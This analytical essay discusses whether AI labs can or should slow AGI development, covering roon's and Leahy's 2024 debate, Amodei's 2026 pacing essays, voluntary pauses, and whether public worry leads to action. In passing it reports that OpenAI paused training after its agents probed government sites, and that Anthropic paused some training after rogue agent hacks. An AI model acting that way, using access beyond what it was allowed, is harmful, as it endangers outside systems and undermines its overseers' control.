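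A conditional pause requires evaluators, because a lab must know that its rivals have stopped before it can respond, but evaluators alone don't slow anything down. Anthropic has since begun working with some evaluators, so it has at least started to keep this promise.

The second step has a legal problem, because competitors who agree to hold back their products look a lot like a cartel. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, reported that Amodei wanted an antitrust waiver from the US government. The government's main response to the labs' worries was less strict with them than either Altman or Amodei had asked for. On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed a voluntary accord covering internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.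 Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

Karpf had objected to that last part before the accord existed. He agreed with Amodei that a commercial race makes the risks worse, but he wrote that "Nothing about the AI future is inevitable", because regulation changes what is profitable for companies to build. He therefore did not want the companies to set their own pace, especially the leading one. If the leading company designs the speed limit, the limit may also protect its lead.

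On the third step, the United States and China agreed in September to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. But within days, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that the president had rejected calls for closer cooperation. Chinese developers therefore remain what the table calls outsiders, and a joint stop by the American labs could delay AGI by no more than China's lag behind them.

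At the end of November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined possible legislation, including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do all the research that produces better AI systems. He also wrote that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". Amodei, who heads Anthropic, is therefore more sceptical of pausing than roon, who had welcomed agreements to pause. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in the hope that rivals will copy its safety practices, and that this leads them to race too. He pointed out that, by Amodei's own account, a company can set a good example from second place.

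### What has actually slowed down

The labs have delayed some work, though not much. On 25 September OpenAI suspended training, evaluation and tool use for its most powerful models because agents had probed government sites. It was the company's second pause in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. On 23 October it announced that it had restarted reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced systems. By then it had tightened its security controls and cut frontier training off from the internet, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

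The pause lasted four weeks. Ball's question had an answer in this case, since misbehaving agents triggered the pause and better containment ended it. OpenAI kept releasing models in the meantime. The French site Le Recul noted in *OpenAI suspend l'entraînement de ses modèles, puis en sort un nouveau* (2026) that the company released a new one, rated "critical" for cybersecurity risk, four days after the suspension.

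Anthropic's delay is longer and more deliberate. In his November essay, Amodei announced that the company had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. Landymore gives the delay as at least six weeks. Amodei said its main purpose was to improve alignment and the security of the model's weights, the files a thief would need, and that no particular security incident had prompted it. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve future ones. If a lab produced such a model every three months, the wait would lengthen each cycle by about 15% at most, and by less if other research continued during it.

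These delays probably postpone AGI by less than their full length. A four-week stop by a lab in second place may not move the date at all. A six-week delay at the leading lab could move it by up to six weeks, but only if the runner-up is at least that far behind and Anthropic's researchers don't make up the time elsewhere. In each case, one company stopped for its own reasons, without requiring its rivals to do the same. As of early December 2026, no leading lab had stopped work because another had agreed to stop too, so the kind of pause that roon welcomed in June had not been tried.

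## Is worrying about timelines idle?

Most people who read roon's February 2024 posts run neither an AI company nor a government. His advice to them, to be anxious about their parents and spouses instead of AGI, depends on an argument with three steps:

1. Worry is useful only where it can change something.
2. Most people cannot affect AGI.
3. So most people should attend to their own lives.

The first step is nearly right, but worry can also help people prepare for things they can't change. Someone who expects AI to do most office work by 2028, for example, might save more money or choose a different degree. Preparing takes some thought about timelines but not much anxiety, and roon was complaining about anxiety. He told Connor Leahy that even AI alignment researchers do better to "think on and play and interrogate these things" than to let neuroticism drive them.

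roon gave ground on the second step when he told Leahy that he and his students were not powerless. In rejecting the e/acc label, he said he was "repelled by the idea of letting the strongest replicator win". He also acted as if his own influence counted. Besides taking his worries about deployment to OpenAI's leadership, he reminded people that alignment research was vital when the company's board fired Sam Altman in November 2023 and took him back within days. It would be odd to do any of this while believing that nothing anyone does matters.

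Mowshowitz found a good message and a bad one in roon's posts. The good message is not to waste time worrying about things you can't affect, advice that may suit most people. The bad one is that no one can affect AGI timelines, a factual claim that even one person with influence over them would refute. roon mostly defended the advice, while his critics mostly attacked the factual claim.

Roon admitted that he had been wrong to worry. Mowshowitz took this to mean that the company had handled each problem, and said most concerns people raise should turn out fine. Raising concerns is still worthwhile even if every one so far has been a false alarm. Leahy was more suspicious, and thought it was no coincidence that roon's managers could reassure him so easily.

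### Duty without fretting

roon described his spirituality as an ancient and uncomplicated one: "find your duty and do it without fretting about the outcome." His main example was Arjuna, the warrior prince of the Bhagavad Gita, a Hindu scripture. Arjuna sees relatives and teachers in the opposing army and doesn't want to fight. His charioteer, the god Krishna, tells him to do his duty as a warrior without attachment to the results. Oppenheimer was roon's modern example, a man who had to build the bomb despite the risk of igniting the atmosphere or creating a violent world.

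Leahy replied at length and talked about shamans, demons and "psychofauna", by which he meant ideas that spread by exploiting people's weaknesses. His two underlying objections were fairly simple.

The first is that feeling good about the world is different from the world being good. Leahy wrote that he cared about how the world is, not about feeling nice. A belief's calming effect is no evidence that it is true or that acting on it will help anyone. He told a story, which he asked readers to treat as fiction, about AI researchers who became depressed because they thought their company's work would end in disaster. They drove into the desert, took a lot of LSD, and came back less stressed and no longer feeling any need to confront their chief executive. The company carried on as before.

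Leahy's other objection was that "duty" can justify anything, depending on which duty you pick. People who build dangerous technology can claim duty as easily as people who try to stop it. He compared roon's ethic to "I was just following orders".

roon reposted this with the comment "He kinda cooked my ass." On 7 March 2024 he gave a fuller reply. He agreed that it matters how the world is. But he pointed out that the world has improved in many ways while people have stayed anxious. Fear of a bad harvest once made a family grow enough food to survive the winter, whereas fear about the next promotion just cripples people. He thought such feelings also make people less able to act, so a calmer person may do more good.

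In discussing duty, roon argued that acting under uncertainty requires commitment. He said Leahy had presumably weighed founding Conjecture against the alternatives but doesn't reopen the question every minute, just as people don't reconsider their marriage whenever someone attractive walks past. Action will fail, in his view, if it constantly has to be justified with new evidence. He said duty doesn't have to mean taking orders, though he thought it could be honourable to let a more farsighted and braver person define your duty for you.

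This is a good defence of commitment, but it doesn't establish what to commit to, so it doesn't answer Leahy's second objection. It also leaves open how often to reconsider. Mowshowitz agreed that nobody can reconsider a great work every day. He said people should almost never reconsider a marriage, but he put building AGI at the opposite extreme because new information keeps arriving and the stakes are so high.

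Oppenheimer's own project illustrates the problem. The physicist Joseph Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project because he feared a German bomb, and left in late 1944 after learning that the Germans had given up on building one. Most of his colleagues stayed. Rotblat had been as committed as they were, but his commitment had a condition attached. (The United States finished the bomb without him, as roon would have predicted.)

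Christian Keil, who joined the thread, read roon as saying that the main forces shaping the world operate above the level of individual intention, and Leahy as saying that the world is a machine people can deliberately alter. Leahy had explained why roon's outlook would be harmful if it were wrong, Keil wrote, but "he never says why you're wrong, just that you are." roon and Leahy both agreed. Leahy said he had criticised the way roon arrives at beliefs because he didn't think he could refute roon's view of AI in a single post. Mowshowitz thought both of the views Keil described were obviously true, since anyone who wants to change large forces has to understand how they work.

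The exchange therefore leaves open whether anyone controls AGI. Leahy showed only that peace of mind isn't a reason to believe it's beyond control.

### Influence outside the labs

roon did give one reason for thinking that ordinary people have no control: he works at OpenAI and feels none himself. The inference assumes that influence falls with distance from the lab, so that if an insider has little, an outsider must have less. That is true of some kinds of influence. An OpenAI researcher can improve a training run and a schoolteacher can't.

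But outsiders can do things a researcher can't. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) counted two occasions in about five weeks of mid-2026 when Washington restricted or delayed access to frontier models. Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic* reported that New York's governor ordered a one-year moratorium on new data centres that use more than 50 megawatts. Organisers held protests against data centres across the United States that July, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78*. The officials have real power over the labs and the organisers may have some over the officials, and neither group needs to know how to train a model.

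It is less clear whether these actions moved the date of AGI. Restricting access can delay customers without delaying research, and a company that can't build in New York can build in Texas. But the actions do show that influence doesn't have to shrink with distance.

People inside the labs seem to agree. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) described executives and researchers who think they can't safely slow the race alone and are urging governments, rivals and outside institutions to restrain everyone. Dario Amodei, who presumably has more control over AI than almost anyone, gave $1 million to a political group that backs AI safety, according to Transformer. Such donations are meant to sway elections, so he evidently thinks voters and officials can do something he can't. If insiders feel powerless, that may be a reason for outsiders to act.

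The blogger Scott Alexander made the same point as a joke. roon had written that it was fine to watch "the dance of the gods" but not to fret about the outcome. Alexander replied that there is only one God, who finds nothing funnier than letting "ordinary mortals gum up the carefully-crafted plans of false demiurges". He cited *The Lord of the Rings*, in which two hobbits defeat a dark lord who is watching for someone more important.

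One voter still has very little influence, but "most people can't do much" doesn't imply that most people shouldn't bother, because a small influence over something enormous can be worth having. Suppose a million people campaign for a law that would cut the risk of human extinction by one percentage point, and the campaign has one chance in a hundred of succeeding. With about 8 billion people alive, the campaign would save 800,000 lives on average, or 0.8 for each campaigner. These numbers are invented, and a campaign for a bad law could do harm.

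The benefit, though, comes from the campaigning, not from lying awake at night. roon complained that political culture treats "generalized anxiety" as "equivalent to civic duty". A commenter on Mowshowitz's post liked this and compared anxious people to someone who keeps pressing a useless button and takes his sore finger as proof that he is a good person. Whether the comparison is fair depends on whether worried people do anything besides worry.

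### Do worried people act?

roon offered three examples of "cosmic eventualities" that people shouldn't spend all their time worrying about: AGI causing ruin, a gamma-ray burst ending mankind, and the wrong candidate dooming the earth to global warming. The examples are not alike. Nobody can do anything about a gamma-ray burst, while people can vote for a different candidate. Climate change is also the shared risk for which psychologists have the best evidence on worry and action.

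In *Climate anxiety, wellbeing and pro-environmental action* (2022), Ogunbode and colleagues surveyed 12,246 people in 32 countries about their climate anxiety, their mental wellbeing and what they did about climate change. People who were more anxious had worse mental wellbeing in 31 of the countries. They reported more environmentally friendly behaviour in 24 and more environmental activism in only 12.

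These results give both sides some support. Climate anxiety is associated with feeling worse in almost every country, as roon would expect, but in most countries it is also associated with taking action. The activism figure is probably more relevant to AGI. Someone worried about the climate can drive less or eat less meat, but there are no similar household changes for AGI, so most of what an ordinary person can do about it is political.

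The survey doesn't establish whether anxiety causes action. Activists may become anxious from reading about floods, or people who care a lot may be both more anxious and more active. An experiment is a better test. In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) tested 11 short interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries, randomly assigning each person to an intervention or a control group. The intervention meant to provoke negative emotions about climate change increased sharing of climate information the most, by 12.1%. The researchers also gave participants a tedious task that would get real trees planted if they kept at it. None of the 11 interventions increased the work people did, and several reduced it.

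The experiment doesn't settle the matter either, because reading alarming text for a few minutes differs from worrying for years. But it suggests that fear does much more to make people spread a message than to make them work. roon is right if the only useful response to AGI is hard, sustained effort, but his argument is weaker if millions of people can help by passing on a warning that politicians then notice.

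### The alarm of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced that he was leaving Anthropic. He had worked on pretraining for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and he said both companies were "gambling with our lives". His warning got over 100 million views, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in 2024 got 6.1 million, and Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026 got about 1 million.

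Four days later, Amodei published his essay calling on the labs to slow down. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Amodei posted it at 10 a.m. and that Elon Musk endorsed it an hour later, Altman at 12:30 p.m. and Demis Hassabis at 7 p.m. Public worry may have forced the labs to respond within a week, though the timing alone does not establish this.

The order of events fits that story, but much of the pressure to slow down came before Coxon resigned. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* notes that Anthropic called for slowing or suspending development in early June, and that Altman said in late July that developers might need to slow down. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that Anthropic had paused some training about a week before the resignation. Two days before it, OpenAI's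 Jakub Pachocki wrote that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" once one takes the stakes seriously, as Axios reported. Altman's reply to Amodei, which Reece reproduced, said that pacing had been a primary topic at OpenAI "in recent weeks", so those discussions must have begun before Coxon left.

Amodei wrote that he had become convinced "over the last few months". Both of the reasons he gave, faster progress since the summer and the attack on Hugging Face, also predate the resignation. This timing isn't conclusive, because chief executives who act out of fear of Congress don't usually say so in writing.

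They had some reason to fear it. The midterm elections were 51 days away, and legislators were begging the Speaker of the House to stay in session and do something about AI. Berkowitz thought that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. Musk's endorsement is some evidence that something changed that week, since he had pointedly stayed out of the industry's earlier joint calls for a slowdown. But the idea was not new to him, as he had signed an open letter in March 2023 asking the labs to pause for at least six months. Amodei's essay may also have persuaded him, or he may not have wanted to be the only one objecting.

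Others suspected different motives. Thompson (2026) allowed in *Frontier Overhangs* that the labs might be sincere but argued that extra time would also help them strategically. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, the whole thing was a bid for regulatory capture or "an election-season psyop".

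Most likely, the labs' leaders already wanted some kind of slowdown, and the alarm affected when they said so and how readily they agreed in public. A lawsuit may provide better evidence. On 18 September, paying subscribers sued the four companies, alleging that the leaders' statements of 12 September amounted to an illegal agreement, according to ABC News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). If the companies have to hand over internal documents, we may learn when Amodei started writing.

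The cause of the alarm is also hard to identify. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, argued that earlier warnings had not spread because conditions were not right, but that by September the Hugging Face attack and OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem had made people more receptive. Coxon had also arranged an exclusive story with the *Wall Street Journal*, and Daniel Kokotajlo's interview on Joe Rogan's very popular podcast came out the same day. Lambert thought that nobody, including Coxon, expected the warning to spread so far. He also thought complete extinction was too unlikely to be worth discussing, so he would not accept the size of the alarm as evidence that the danger was real.

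Coxon's case is still awkward for roon's argument. Anthropic could presumably replace his work on pretraining, just as roon said OpenAI could lose half its staff and still get to AGI, but it couldn't undo an insider's public warning. That warning mattered only because a great many people with no connection to any lab were worried enough to pass it on. It didn't move President Trump, at least at first. He said on 13 September that "very negative forces" were bringing up things that "won't happen". It may have moved voters, though. The *AI Safety Newsletter* from the Center for AI Safety, which campaigns on AI risk, headlined its issue after the November midterms "US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation".

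In 2024 roon had told people anxious about AGI to turn their attention to something else. In 2026 he said that it is "quite unpleasant" to take AGI seriously, and that having a way to slow down would itself reduce people's anxiety. He was now suggesting a way to reduce the cause of their anxiety, which is much closer to what Leahy had wanted from him.
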